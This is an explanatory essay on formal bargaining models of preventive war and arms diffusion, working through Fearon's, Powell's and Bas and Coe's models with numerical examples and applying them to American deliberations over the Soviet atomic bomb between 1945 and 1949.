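# Formal Models of Arms Diffusion and Preventive War

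## Why an expected shift in military power can lead to war

A preventive war is one that a state starts to stop another from growing stronger. Levy's *Preventive War* describes the reasoning as "better now than later", meaning that a government that expects its relative power to decline would rather fight now than face a stronger rival's demands, or a war on worse terms, later. Power can shift gradually, as when one economy outgrows another, or suddenly, as when a state acquires a new weapon. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a sudden shift. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007, and American officials debated a strike on North Korea's nuclear plants in 1994.

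Arms diffusion is the spread of a military technology from the states that first have it to others. A state that would lose power from the spread sometimes attacks to prevent it, but often does not. The United States, for example, did not use force to stop the Soviet Union, and later China, from getting nuclear weapons. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have built models to explain why states attack in some cases and not in others. Most of these models have two players, both states that act like a single person with fixed goals. The rising state, B, may acquire the weapon, and if it does, it gains power relative to the declining state, A.

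### The bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that any account of war between rational governments has to explain why war recurs even though it is costly. Suppose two states fight over a province and one of them ends up with two thirds of it. Had they agreed on that division beforehand, each would hold the same land and both would have avoided the costs of fighting. Neither the governments' belief that the war was worth its cost nor the absence of a world government to forbid it explains why they failed to reach such an agreement.

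Fearon illustrates the point with two players who must divide $100. Either can choose war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player. Neither will accept less than $30 in a bargain, but any split that gives each player more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

The general version sets the value of everything in dispute at 1. State A wins a war with probability p, the winner takes all, and the war costs the two sides c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>. War is worth p − c<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> to B, so both prefer peace to war if A's share of a settlement lies between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>. The width of this interval, called the bargaining range, is the sum of the two sides' costs. If A has a 0.8 chance of winning and each side's cost is 0.05, the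 range runs from 0.75 to 0.85. The costs are relative to the stakes, so two states with little to gain from each other have high costs even if a war would do little damage.

Fearon's argument that such a range exists requires that both states recognise that there is some true probability of victory, that neither enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the thing in dispute is divisible. The divisibility assumption looks the weakest. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870, for example, began with a quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and nobody proposed sharing it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, replied that even a throne leaves room for a deal. War over an indivisible prize is in effect a lottery that also destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to draw lots at the same odds. However, the loser of the draw could refuse to accept the result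 and fight anyway.

That leaves two reasons why rational states might miss a bargain. One is private information. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian view by announcing that its army was good, because any government would say so, and explaining how it meant to win would have spoiled the plan. The other is that one side cannot commit to keeping the bargain. Powell argues that research had relied too heavily on private information. In most models of that kind, the states would settle if they knew each other better, but Britain in 1939 moved towards war as it became surer of what Hitler wanted.

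### The commitment problem

Preventive war is a type of commitment failure. Suppose that state B is weak this year and will be strong next year. B does not want a war while it is weak, so it has every reason to offer state A a generous settlement now. A would gladly accept if the settlement were going to last. But next year B will have better odds in a war, and it will use the threat of one to demand more. Both governments can foresee this, and no court or police force can enforce the original terms, so A cannot rely on B's promise to keep them, even if B makes it sincerely.

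In Fearon's model, the declining state, A, attacks to avoid the peace it would later have to accept. This can happen even if neither side misunderstands the other, B is not especially aggressive, and A does not expect an invasion. A also has a commitment problem, because next year it will prefer yielding to B's larger demands over fighting. If it could bind itself to fight instead, B would gain no leverage from its new strength and A would have no need to attack now.

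Fearon's historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, but it could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which Austro-Hungarian leaders saw as a threat to their empire's survival. In principle, Russia could have averted a preventive attack by promising restraint there. But such a promise would have been so clearly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing, because a stronger Russia would have been tempted to break it and Austria-Hungary would have had to accept the more aggressive policy.

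The example also shows a limit of the theory. German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would give way, so Fearon concludes that the preventive motive made Berlin more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself. Levy goes further and says he knows of no war for which the preventive motive alone was sufficient. A model that isolates this motive can therefore show when the motive is strong, but it cannot predict a particular war.

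B might escape the problem by giving away some of its strength instead of promising not to use it. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory would let its neighbours make matching gains, so they had less reason to attack it. This remedy may fail if the weapon is powerful enough. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, point out that a transfer made in advance does not remove the coming shift, so A would soon ask for another. They also note that transfers large enough to offset a decisive weapon would threaten the existence of the state that made them.

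Powell derives exactly how much B can offer A without making a promise it would later break. In the present period, B can hand over everything in dispute. From the next period on, B can credibly leave A only what remains after B has taken as much as it could get by fighting, because B will never settle for less than that. If the whole package is worth less to A than war today, A attacks. This happens when the amount B can secure by force grows from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the value that peace would save for the two sides together.

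### A certain shift, worked through

A numerical example illustrates the limit, using Bas and Coe's model simplified so that B is certain to acquire the weapon next period unless A attacks first. The two states share a benefit worth 1 in every period, forever. A now has a 0.8 chance of winning a war. The winner takes the whole benefit permanently, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05 in the period it is fought and in every later one. The discount factor, δ, is 0.95, so a benefit next period is worth 95 per cent of the same benefit today. A benefit of 1 in every period is therefore worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 in total if it starts now, and 19 if it starts next period.

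Game theorists solve such problems by backward induction. *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel 2003) defines this as finding the best choice at the last move, taking that choice as given, and working back to the first move. Here, the analysis starts with the bargain that A and B will reach once B has the weapon.

Suppose the shift lowers A's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.8 − Δ and raises B's from 0.2 to 0.2 + Δ. War will then be worth 0.2 + Δ − 0.05 = 0.15 + Δ per period to B, so B will insist on at least that much. A can keep at most the remainder, 0.85 − Δ per period.

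Now step back to the present. The best that B can do for A is to concede the entire benefit today and leave it 0.85 − Δ in every period afterwards. To A this is worth

1 + 19 × (0.85 − Δ) = 17.15 − 19Δ.

If A attacks today, it expects 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75 per period, and 0.75 × 20 = 15 in all. So A attacks if

15 > 17.15 − 19Δ, that is, if Δ > 2.15/19 ≈ 0.113.

A expects a payoff of 15 from war. If its chance of winning will fall from 0.8 to 0.7, peace is worth up to 17.15 − 1.9 = 15.25, which can be enough to satisfy A. If the chance will fall to 0.65, peace is worth at most 17.15 − 2.85 = 14.3, so A goes to war. In that case A would get at most 0.7 × 19 = 13.3 from the future, so it would need 1.7 today to match its payoff from war, but only 1 is available.

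Even when A's chance of winning is going to fall to 0.65, there is a settlement that both sides prefer to war. If A took 0.8 of the benefit in every period and B took 0.2, A would receive 16 in total instead of the 15 it expects from war, and B would receive 4 instead of 3. But from next period B could expect 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30 per period by fighting, more than the 0.20 it had agreed to, so it would break the agreement. Because A can foresee this, B cannot prevent war by promising to keep the agreement, even though war leaves B with a quarter less than the agreement would.

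Powell's condition gives the same threshold. Peace saves the two sides 0.05 each per period, or 0.1 × 20 = 2 in total, which is the bargaining surplus. By fighting today, B could secure 0.15 × 20 = 3. By fighting next period, it could secure (0.15 + Δ) × 20, which is worth 2.85 + 19Δ today. B's gain from waiting is therefore 19Δ − 0.15, which exceeds the surplus of 2 when Δ is greater than 2.15/19.

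For other values of p, δ and the costs, the threshold is

Δ > c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub> + (1 − p + c<sub>A</sub>) × (1 − δ)/δ.

The costs of war contribute 0.10 of the 0.113 threshold. The other 0.013 comes from the extra share that B can hand over today, which is small because it lasts for one period while the loss of power is permanent. Raising each side's cost to 0.10 lifts the threshold to about 0.22. Lowering δ to 0.8 instead lifts it to about 0.16, since a government that cares less about the future will accept a larger loss of power. If the two sides' costs add up to 0.8 or more, no shift is large enough to cause preventive war, because A's chance of winning cannot fall by more than the 0.8 it starts with.

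The threshold of 0.113 rests on the assumption that, after the shift, A keeps as much as B can be brought to concede. In Fearon's model, which swaps the labels A and B, the rising state makes all the demands and keeps everything that peace saves. The declining state gets only what it could get by fighting, which in the example is 0.75 − Δ per period. Peace is then worth 1 + 19 × (0.75 − Δ) = 15.25 − 19Δ to A, and A attacks if its chance of winning will fall by more than 0.25/19, or about 0.013. (In Fearon's model, each side bears the cost of war once instead of in every period, but a single cost of 1 equals a cost of 0.05 per period here and gives the same threshold.) A drop of more than 0.113 therefore leads to war however the later bargaining goes. If the drop is between 0.013 and 0.113, the outcome depends on how much of the later surplus A can expect to keep.

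*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) extends the model to shifts over any number of periods and finds that slow, persistent ones can also cause war, sometimes after a delay. In the example, A's chance of winning might fall by 0.05 in each of the next three periods, from 0.8 to 0.65. Each step is well below the 0.113 threshold for a single drop. But even if B concedes everything for three periods and as much as it credibly can from then on, A receives about 14.86, slightly less than the 15 it expects from attacking now. If the decline stops after two steps, peace is worth about 15.49 to A, and A does not attack. A's decision depends on the whole expected decline, so a test based only on year-to-year changes will miss some of the danger.

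### Preventive and preemptive attack

Preventive and preemptive attacks differ, although governments and newspapers often use the terms interchangeably. A state attacks preemptively to gain the advantage of striking first when it thinks an assault is about to come. Levy adds that a state that preempts does not want a war but believes it has no choice, whereas a state that acts preventively wants one soon, to avoid the risk of a worse one later. A state that wants a preventive war may still prefer the other side to make the first move. In 1914 German leaders insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that Russia would be blamed.

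Fearon compares preemption to two gunslingers in a place with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Between states, the danger depends on how much an attacker gains by striking first. Suppose, in the one-period version of the model, that A wins with probability 0.87 if it strikes first and 0.73 if B does, and that war costs each side 0.05. A will refrain from attacking only if it holds at least 0.82 of what is in dispute, and B only if A holds no more than 0.78. No division satisfies both, because the advantage of striking first, 0.14, is larger than the combined cost of war, 0.10.

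Powell traces both preemptive and preventive attacks to a shift in power. A state that keeps bargaining when it could have attacked gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power towards the rival. Pure preemption is hard to find in history, though. Fearon notes that European leaders in July 1914 saw a large advantage in striking first, but they had been at peace with the same weapons until that month. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and make other causes of war more dangerous. Preventive motives seem to him both more common and more important, and he cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

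### What the simple model leaves out

In the worked example, A knows that the shift is coming, how large it will be and when it will arrive. But real weapons programmes may fail, or take three years or fifteen. Bas and Coe therefore replace the certain shift with a probability λ of diffusion in each period, so A has to weigh the size of the loss against the likelihood that it will come soon. A can then attack to prevent a shift that would never have happened, or wait and find that B has succeeded early.

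All the models so far treat the shift in power as exogenous, meaning that it happens to the players, as economic or population growth might. But a state decides whether to start a bomb programme. If B can choose whether to invest in the weapon, the shift is endogenous, and B will consider A's likely response before spending the money. The threat of attack may then be enough to keep B from trying. Bas and Coe defend treating diffusion as exogenous where the weapon is cheap compared with the power it brings and A could not detect cheating on an agreement to do without it. B will always want the weapon in such cases, so modelling its choice adds little.

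The models also differ in what A can observe. A may not know whether a programme exists, in which case it risks attacking a state that is building nothing. Or it may know of the programme but not how far it has got. American leaders in the 1940s were sure that the Soviet Union was trying to build a bomb, but not how long it would take. In a model in which B has just one chance to build the weapon, secrecy no longer helps B once A has discovered the programme. Bas and Coe show that when progress takes many periods, B has reason to hide its progress even from a rival that knows about the programme, because A will then never be sure that success is close.

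An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own. In the worked example with a drop of 0.15, A's attack is part of an equilibrium, since no concession that B could credibly make would leave A better off. Sometimes, however, no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. For example, B may be able to build the weapon in secret, so that A must decide whether to attack without knowing if B has built it. If A were sure to attack, B would avoid the expense of building, and the attack would be pointless. But B would build if A were sure to hold back, and A would then wish it had attacked. The equilibrium in this case uses mixed strategies, in which each player chooses between its actions at random with set probabilities, so that its opponent cannot predict the choice. B builds only some of the time and A attacks only some of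 the time, so A sometimes attacks a state that has built nothing.

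## The Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1949: a weapon copied at an unknown date

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, ending a four-year American monopoly. American leaders had expected to lose a great advantage once the Soviets had the bomb, and senior officials in the Truman administration seriously considered a preventive attack. In a private note of June 1946, Truman wrote of getting "plenty of Atomic Bombs on hand" and dropping one on Stalin. Yet the United States never used force to stop the Soviet programme. Bas and Coe's explanation depends on when American leaders thought the Soviet bomb would arrive.

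### The price of waiting one more period

In Bas and Coe's model of one-sided diffusion, A has the weapon and B acquires it with probability λ in each period. A wins a war with probability p<sub>10</sub> while only A has the weapon, and with a lower probability p<sub>11</sub> once both do. Bas and Coe assume that λ is at least as high as it would be if neither side had the weapon, because B now knows that the weapon works and can try to steal the design.

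Once B succeeds, no further shift in power will come, so the two sides settle for good and, as in the earlier example, A keeps at most p<sub>11</sub> + c<sub>B</sub> of the benefit. (In the accepted manuscript, the statement of this result has p<sub>10</sub> − c<sub>A</sub> in one place where the proof requires p<sub>11</sub> − c<sub>A</sub>.)

Suppose that p<sub>10</sub> is 0.8 and p<sub>11</sub> is 0.4, while war still reduces each side's payoff by 0.05 per period and δ is still 0.95. War today is again worth 15 to A. After diffusion, A will hold 0.45 per period, worth 9. So if A waits and B succeeds, A is 6 worse off than if it could still fight on the old terms.

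While A waits, however, B can concede the whole benefit. A then receives 1 this period instead of the 0.75 it would get from war, a gain of 0.25. Against that gain stands a chance λ of losing 6 next period, which is worth 5.7 today. A attacks if

5.7λ > 0.25, that is, if λ > 0.25/5.7 ≈ 0.044.

Because λ never changes in this version, A faces the same choice in every period until B succeeds. If waiting one period is a mistake, waiting longer is too. For other values, the condition for war is

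p<sub>10</sub> − c<sub>A</sub> + [δ/(1 − δ)]λ(p<sub>10</sub> − p<sub>11</sub>) > 1 + [δ/(1 − δ)]λ(c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>).

The left side is A's payoff from fighting in the current period plus the power that fighting would protect, weighted by the chance of losing it. The right side is the whole benefit for one period plus the surplus from peace that A expects to keep after B succeeds. If λ is 1, the condition reduces to the threshold for a shift that is certain to happen.

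If a period is a year, a λ of 0.044 means that B will need about 23 years on average. A would be starting a war over a weapon that it did not expect for two decades. The reason is that war in this example is cheap and victory is permanent. The threshold rises quickly with the cost of war:

| Cost of war to each side, per period | A attacks if λ exceeds | Average wait for diffusion at that rate |
|---|---|---|
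| 0.05 | 0.044 | 23 years |
| 0.10 | 0.079 | 13 years |
| 0.15 | 0.18 | 5 years |
| 0.18 | 0.50 | 2 years |
| 0.19 | no value of λ | – |

Higher war costs make A less willing to attack for two reasons. With costs of 0.15, A gains 0.35 by putting off the war for a period, because fighting would bring it only 0.65. A also loses less if B succeeds. War is now worth 13 to A, and B, which also wants to avoid an expensive war, will leave A with 0.55 per period after diffusion, worth 11. The loss is 2 instead of 6, or 1.9 in today's terms, so A attacks only if the probability that B succeeds next period is above 0.35/1.9, or about 0.18. With costs of 0.19, A would not attack even if it knew that B would succeed next period.

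A smaller shift in power also raises the threshold. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.6 and the costs were 0.05, A would attack at any λ above 0.13. But even a very large shift does not lead to war if it is unlikely enough. If B's weapon would leave A with no chance of winning, A would still hold off while λ was below about 0.019. In the models where the shift is certain, a drop that large always causes war at these costs.

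### Why A waits, and how B can get lucky

A bomb programme usually gets closer to success as scientists learn and factories open, so Bas and Coe also study a version in which λ rises each period until it reaches a ceiling. They prove that if the shift in power is larger than the combined costs of war, each period in which B fails makes attacking more attractive relative to peace.

The threshold does not change. In the low-cost example, A still weighs a gain of 0.25 from postponing the war against a chance λ of losing 5.7. It waits while the chance of diffusion in the coming period is below 0.044 and attacks in the first period when that chance is higher. The total time B is likely to need does not matter by itself, so A might be sure that B will have the weapon within ten years and still see no reason to fight this year.

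But B may succeed while A is waiting. Suppose A believes that B will finish within the next 30 years and that every year is equally likely. B's chance of finishing in the first year is 1/30, or 0.033, so A waits. If B has not finished after eight years, 22 possible years remain, the chance for the next year is 1/22, or 0.045, and A attacks. By then B has had a 27 per cent chance (8/30) of getting the weapon first. With costs of 0.15, A waits until only five possible years remain, which gives B an 83 per cent chance (25/30).

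Bas and Coe say that B gets "lucky" in such a case. A meant to fight but missed its chance, though someone who looked only at the outcome might conclude that A had never thought the weapon worth a war.

Because A waits, B gains by hiding its progress. If A could watch every step, it could safely wait to attack until B was about to succeed. In the 30-year example, B's 27 per cent chance of getting the weapon would fall to zero, and B would also suffer a war. If A sees nothing, it has to guess from its own experience and what it knows of B's science. The harder the weapon is to make, the more chances B has to make mistakes or lose time, and the wider the range of years in which A thinks B might succeed. The chance A assigns to any one year may then never reach the threshold.

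B also cannot protect itself by announcing that its work is going badly, since it would say so whether or not it was true. Inspections are more convincing, because a state far from success might admit inspectors to head off an attack, while one that was nearly there would keep them out for as long as it could. A must also decide how to revise its estimate as evidence comes in, a problem American leaders faced with China's programme in the early 1960s.

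### What Washington expected

The model requires that A know about the programme but not its progress, and the United States was in that position after 1945. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how the official estimates changed. In October 1946, American analysts expected the Soviets to be able to produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947, they thought a bomb before 1953 doubtful and one before 1951 almost impossible. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to Truman, gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable.

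CIA analysts repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. They did so again on 20 September, according to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. By then an American aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska had picked up radioactive traces of the explosion. Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

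Nobody in Washington seems to have turned these dates into yearly probabilities, so the figures here are made up to illustrate what the dates imply. Suppose the chance of a Soviet bomb was 1 per cent for 1949 and, if the Soviets had not yet succeeded, 3 per cent for 1950, 10 per cent for 1951 and 30 per cent for 1952. With costs of 0.05 per side, A would attack at the start of 1951, by which time there would be about a 4 per cent chance that B had already succeeded. With costs of 0.15 per side, A would attack at the start of 1952, and that chance would be about 14 per cent.

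But "luck" is a misleading word for what happened. Holloway points out in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the test came twenty months later than the target the Soviet government had set in 1946. In Bas and Coe's model both sides know the true λ, so an early success is an unlikely event, whereas in 1949 the Americans had the wrong λ. This distinction makes no difference to A's decision, since A can act only on what it believes, but better intelligence could have corrected the mistake.

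Much of the error came from estimates of the Soviet uranium supply. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, with a uranium content of at least 50 per cent, while Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2 per cent. Analysts concluded from pre-war geological surveys that a shortage of ore would hold the Soviets back. But from late 1946, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons of calcium a month to the Soviet Union, enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. In June 1947 the analysts set the finding aside because it did not fit their figures for Soviet ore.

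They also based their timetable on the American project. Steury notes that this left out what the Soviets gained from German scientists, published information and espionage, and from knowing that a bomb could work.

### What the spies contributed

Soviet agents had penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb. The first Soviet device yielded about 22 kilotons, and the Lyncean Group, a scientific discussion club, judges that espionage may have made it very similar to the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. American analysts did not know how much the Soviets had learned. A few weeks after the test, a senator asked the CIA's director how the Soviets could have found the best method without help, and the director cited the quality of Soviet science. The arrest of the physicist Klaus Fuchs some months later revealed part of the true answer.

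Burr estimates that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, they would have tested their bomb in 1950 or 1951, still about two years or more before the date the CIA thought most probable. Spying therefore accounts for at most about half of the error in the American forecast. The misjudgement about uranium would have caused a surprise even without spies.

In the model's terms, espionage raised the true λ but left A's estimate of it unchanged. Bas and Coe add that espionage gave the Soviets a reason to keep hiding their progress. If the Americans did not know about the spies, their estimate of λ had to be too low. If they did know, they would presumably feed the spies false information, and the Soviets would be further from success than they believed. Either way, the Soviets could expect the Americans to think the bomb was further off than the Soviets themselves did.

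The Soviets had another motive for secrecy besides fear of a preventive attack. They kept quiet even after the test, when B in the model no longer has a reason to hide. According to Burr, they wanted to avoid giving the United States an incentive to speed up its own weapons programme. Even after Truman's announcement, Soviet officials did not admit to a test and tried to suggest that they had possessed the bomb since 1947.

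### Waiting, or unwilling to fight at all?

Bas and Coe argue that American leaders may have been putting off a preventive war until the Soviet bomb was close. Their main evidence is that the United States rearmed only after the Soviet test. Truman ordered a review of strategy, and the resulting paper, NSC 68, called in April 1950 for a rapid build-up of conventional and nuclear forces. Bas and Coe say the United States then reached the readiness it wanted within two years. They add that it could have done the same between 1946 and 1948, but had no reason to hurry while it believed the Soviets needed several more years to build a bomb.

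The Korean War broke out between the loss of the monopoly and the build-up, so the timing is weaker evidence than it seems that one caused the other. Holloway notes that NSC 68's recommendations seemed unrealistic when Truman received them and gained new relevance when the war began in June 1950. The defence budget tripled between 1950 and 1953, but the loss of the monopoly alone might not have produced nearly so large an increase.

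A more common explanation is that the losses in a war would have been too great. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet army could retaliate in Europe. The United States also had too few bombs and bombers to cover the Soviet targets, and it did not know enough about the nuclear plants to limit an attack to them. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The war plan that the chiefs approved that December assumed that Western Europe would fall and that the Allies would have to fight their way back, as they had in 1944 and 1945.

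In the model, such findings raise the cost of war and also lower p<sub>10</sub>, because an arsenal that cannot defeat the enemy does not give A a 0.8 chance of victory. If p<sub>10</sub> is 0.6 and the rest of the low-cost example stays the same, the threshold for λ rises from 0.044 to about 0.24.

Bas and Coe reply that the lack of preparation itself needs explaining. A government that expected to lose its monopoly within a year might have kept its army and built more bombs, which would have reduced its losses in a war. They cite the historian Michael Gordin, who thinks advocates of an attack failed mainly because the armed forces never had confidence in their own strength, but also says that long estimates of the time the Soviets would need to build a bomb discouraged a strike.

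The reply creates a problem for their own argument. If preparing for war took two years, a government that meant to strike before the Soviets could build a bomb had to start two years before the earliest plausible date. That date was mid-1950, so rearmament had to begin by mid-1948. The United States did not rearm then, which is consistent with deliberate waiting only if American leaders relied on the most probable date, 1953, and accepted the risk of an earlier one.

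A state that was waiting for the right moment would also have watched the Soviet programme closely, since in the model A benefits greatly from seeing B's progress clearly. American intelligence gave the subject little attention. The CIA office responsible for the forecast wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and Steury found that none was devoted to Soviet atomic energy. The Air Force built a system to detect nuclear explosions, but it could reveal a Soviet bomb only after it was too late to prevent it. Soviet secrecy partly explains this record, but not why analysts neglected the evidence from Bitterfeld.

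### Moral objections

Some writers think moral objections mattered more than military weakness. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the Pentagon, argues that a strong American aversion to starting wars was probably the most important reason the United States did not use its monopoly. An attack would have killed millions of civilians, and American leaders doubted that the public would support it. Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war spread widely after 1945 and influenced planning, but that its supporters often spoke of it cryptically because it violated the ideal of never striking first.

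A moral objection can enter the model as part of c<sub>A</sub>, the cost of war to A, and it raises the threshold like any other cost. This makes the historical record hard to interpret. An official who called preventive war immoral in 1947 might have opposed it under any circumstances, or might have objected only because the Soviet bomb seemed years away.

In the model, A's opportunity ends when B gets the weapon. Bas and Coe place that moment in September 1949, when the United States detected the test, because they say the Soviets had delayed testing until they had enough material for more bombs. Holloway's dates contradict that claim. The Soviets had enough plutonium for a second bomb only on 1 November 1949, and for a third on 28 December. They had at most a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

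The United States therefore kept a large lead for at least two years after the test, while its own forces grew and it no longer doubted that the Soviets could build a bomb. If it had held back mainly because it believed the bomb was distant, it should have attacked in these years. It did not, which suggests that the expected material losses or moral objections were enough to prevent war by themselves. This is not conclusive, because American leaders did not know how small the Soviet arsenal was. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence thought that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States, and for officials who believed this, the shift in power had already happened.

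Soviet behaviour gives the model less support than Bas and Coe suggest. They say that Moscow avoided provoking a war before it had the bomb and became bolder afterwards, above all by approving North Korea's invasion of the South. But Holloway finds that Stalin took a hard line from September 1945, because he feared that compromise would look like weakness and invite more pressure. Almost four weeks after the test, the Soviet leadership was still telling North Korea not to attack. Stalin had changed his mind by the end of January 1950, and the communist victory in China seems to have mattered more to him than the bomb.

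### War exhaustion

A different model, in Spaniel's (2015) *Arms Negotiation, War Exhaustion, and the Credibility of Preventive War*, starts from the Soviet decision to build the bomb and treats the shift in power as endogenous. Spaniel asks why some states give up weapons programmes in return for concessions and others do not.

If A can never credibly threaten a preventive war, the two sides can make a deal. A offers B concessions large enough that the weapon is not worth building, and both gain because B saves the expense. A has to keep making the concessions, since B could otherwise start to build. The deal fails if A cannot fight today but will be able to later. Once A has recovered, it can stop the concessions and threaten to attack if B responds by building. B foresees this, so it builds while A still cannot fight. The deal therefore fails because B cannot rely on A to continue the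 concessions, rather than because A cannot rely on B's restraint.

Spaniel applies this to the Soviet Union. After the Second World War, the United States was too exhausted to credibly threaten another large war, but Moscow expected it to recover, so the Soviets had limited time to build the bomb safely. In this account, the cost of war, c<sub>A</sub>, starts high and falls, whereas in Bas and Coe's it stays the same and λ rises. Both accounts predict that the United States would be more willing to attack in 1953 than in 1947, so its failure to attack in the 1940s is consistent with either.

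Spaniel's account implies that the United States would still have been unwilling to fight if it had learned in the spring of 1949 that a Soviet test was only months away, while Bas and Coe's implies that it might have attacked. Records from before the test could help to decide between them, for example a paper that used the intelligence estimates to set a date for preventive war, or a discussion of what to do if the test came earlier than estimated. A sharp change in the official forecast would also have been informative, because only an explanation based on timing predicts that interest in an attack would rise with it. But the forecast moved later between 1946 and 1948 and hardly changed after that.

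Soviet records bear more directly on Spaniel's argument. Stalin ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. He may have been hurrying to finish before American war-weariness passed, or he may have wanted the bomb whatever the Americans did. Evidence that his advisers expected the war-weariness to pass, and chose their pace accordingly, would favour Spaniel. The 1946 talks on international control of atomic energy are also relevant. If they failed mainly because neither side could check what the other was building, that supports Bas and Coe's assumption that no arms control agreement was enforceable. If they failed mainly because the Soviets doubted that American concessions would last, that supports Spaniel.

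Bas and Coe concede that their model cannot show whether the costs of war alone were enough to restrain the United States, or whether it also had to believe that the Soviets were years away from a bomb. They claim only that evidence of unpreparedness and moral doubt does not settle the question, since a government that thought it had time to wait would have left much the same record.

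## Muskets in New Zealand and the 1967 Arab–Israeli war: when either side may get the weapon

The United States already had the bomb when it was deciding whether to fight to keep its monopoly. Bas and Coe also model an earlier stage, in which neither state has the weapon and either may get it first. At this stage A also has to worry that B, if it gets the weapon first, might attack to stop A from catching up, rather than just demand concessions. The models described so far leave out this danger because in them power only shifts towards B.

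### The expected shift in power

In each period, A acquires the weapon with probability λ<sub>A</sub> and B with probability λ<sub>B</sub>. A's chance of winning a war is p<sub>00</sub> while neither side has the weapon, p<sub>10</sub> if only A has it, p<sub>01</sub> if only B has it, and p<sub>11</sub> if both do. The expected power shift, Δp, is the average change in A's chance of winning from this period to the next:

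Δp = λ<sub>A</sub>(1 − λ<sub>B</sub>)(p<sub>10</sub> − p<sub>00</sub>) + (1 − λ<sub>A</sub>)λ<sub>B</sub>(p<sub>01</sub> − p<sub>00</sub>) + λ<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>B</sub>(p<sub>11</sub> − p<sub>00</sub>).

The three terms cover success by A alone, by B alone, and by both at once. Since A is the declining state, Δp is zero or negative.

Bas and Coe give eight sets of example values, all with a discount factor of 0.9 and war costs of 0.1 per period for each side. In one of them, A has a 0.1 chance of getting the weapon in each period and B has a 0.2 chance. A's chance of winning is 0.6 now. It would rise to 0.85 if only A had the weapon, fall to 0.15 if only B had it, and be 0.5 if both did. Then

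Δp = 0.020 − 0.081 − 0.002 = −0.063.

To decide whether to attack, A has to work out what would happen after each possible outcome. With this discount factor, a benefit of 1 in every period is worth 10 in total, so war today is worth (0.6 − 0.1) × 10 = 5 to A. If A waits, B can concede the whole benefit for one period, which is worth 1. The next period then brings one of four situations:

| Who has the weapon next period | Probability | What follows | Worth to A at that point |
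|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.72 | A can still attack on today's terms | 5.0 |
| Only A | 0.08 | A attacks to protect its lead | 7.5 |
| Only B | 0.18 | B attacks to protect its lead | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.02 | Peace | 6.0 |

The average of these payoffs is 4.41, or 3.97 in today's terms. Waiting is therefore worth 4.97 to A, slightly less than the 5 it expects from war, so it attacks before anyone has the weapon.

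In general, war occurs at this stage if

p<sub>00</sub> − c<sub>A</sub> − [δ/(1 − δ)]Δp > 1 + δS<sub>A</sub>.

S<sub>A</sub> is A's expected gain from continued peace. It is how much better off A would be under a settlement than in a war once the weapon has arrived, averaged over the ways it might arrive next period. An outcome that leads to war adds nothing to S<sub>A</sub>. In the example, peace follows only if both sides get the weapon in the same period. This has a probability of 0.02, and A would then gain 2 by not fighting, so S<sub>A</sub> is 0.04. The left side is 0.5 + 9 × 0.063 = 1.067 and the right side is 1 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 1.036.

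### How fear of a later war can start one now

The war in the example does not occur if A's chance of copying the weapon, once B has it, is 0.15 per period instead of 0.25. B's lead is then safe enough that B prefers a settlement to an attack. The settlement leaves A with 0.25 per period, worth 2.5, whereas an attack by B would have left it with 0.5. Waiting is now worth about 5.29 to A, which is more than war. Δp and A's prospects in a war today are the same as before, so A attacked in the original example only because it expected B to attack later.

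Levy and others had long argued that fear of a future war could be a motive for attacking now, but Fearon's model and others like it ruled this out. In those models, power only ever shifts toward one state. That state has no reason to start a war, so its rival has no reason to fear one. In Bas and Coe's model, if B gets the weapon first, it may then want a preventive war of its own to protect its lead, so its rival can have reason to fear a future war.

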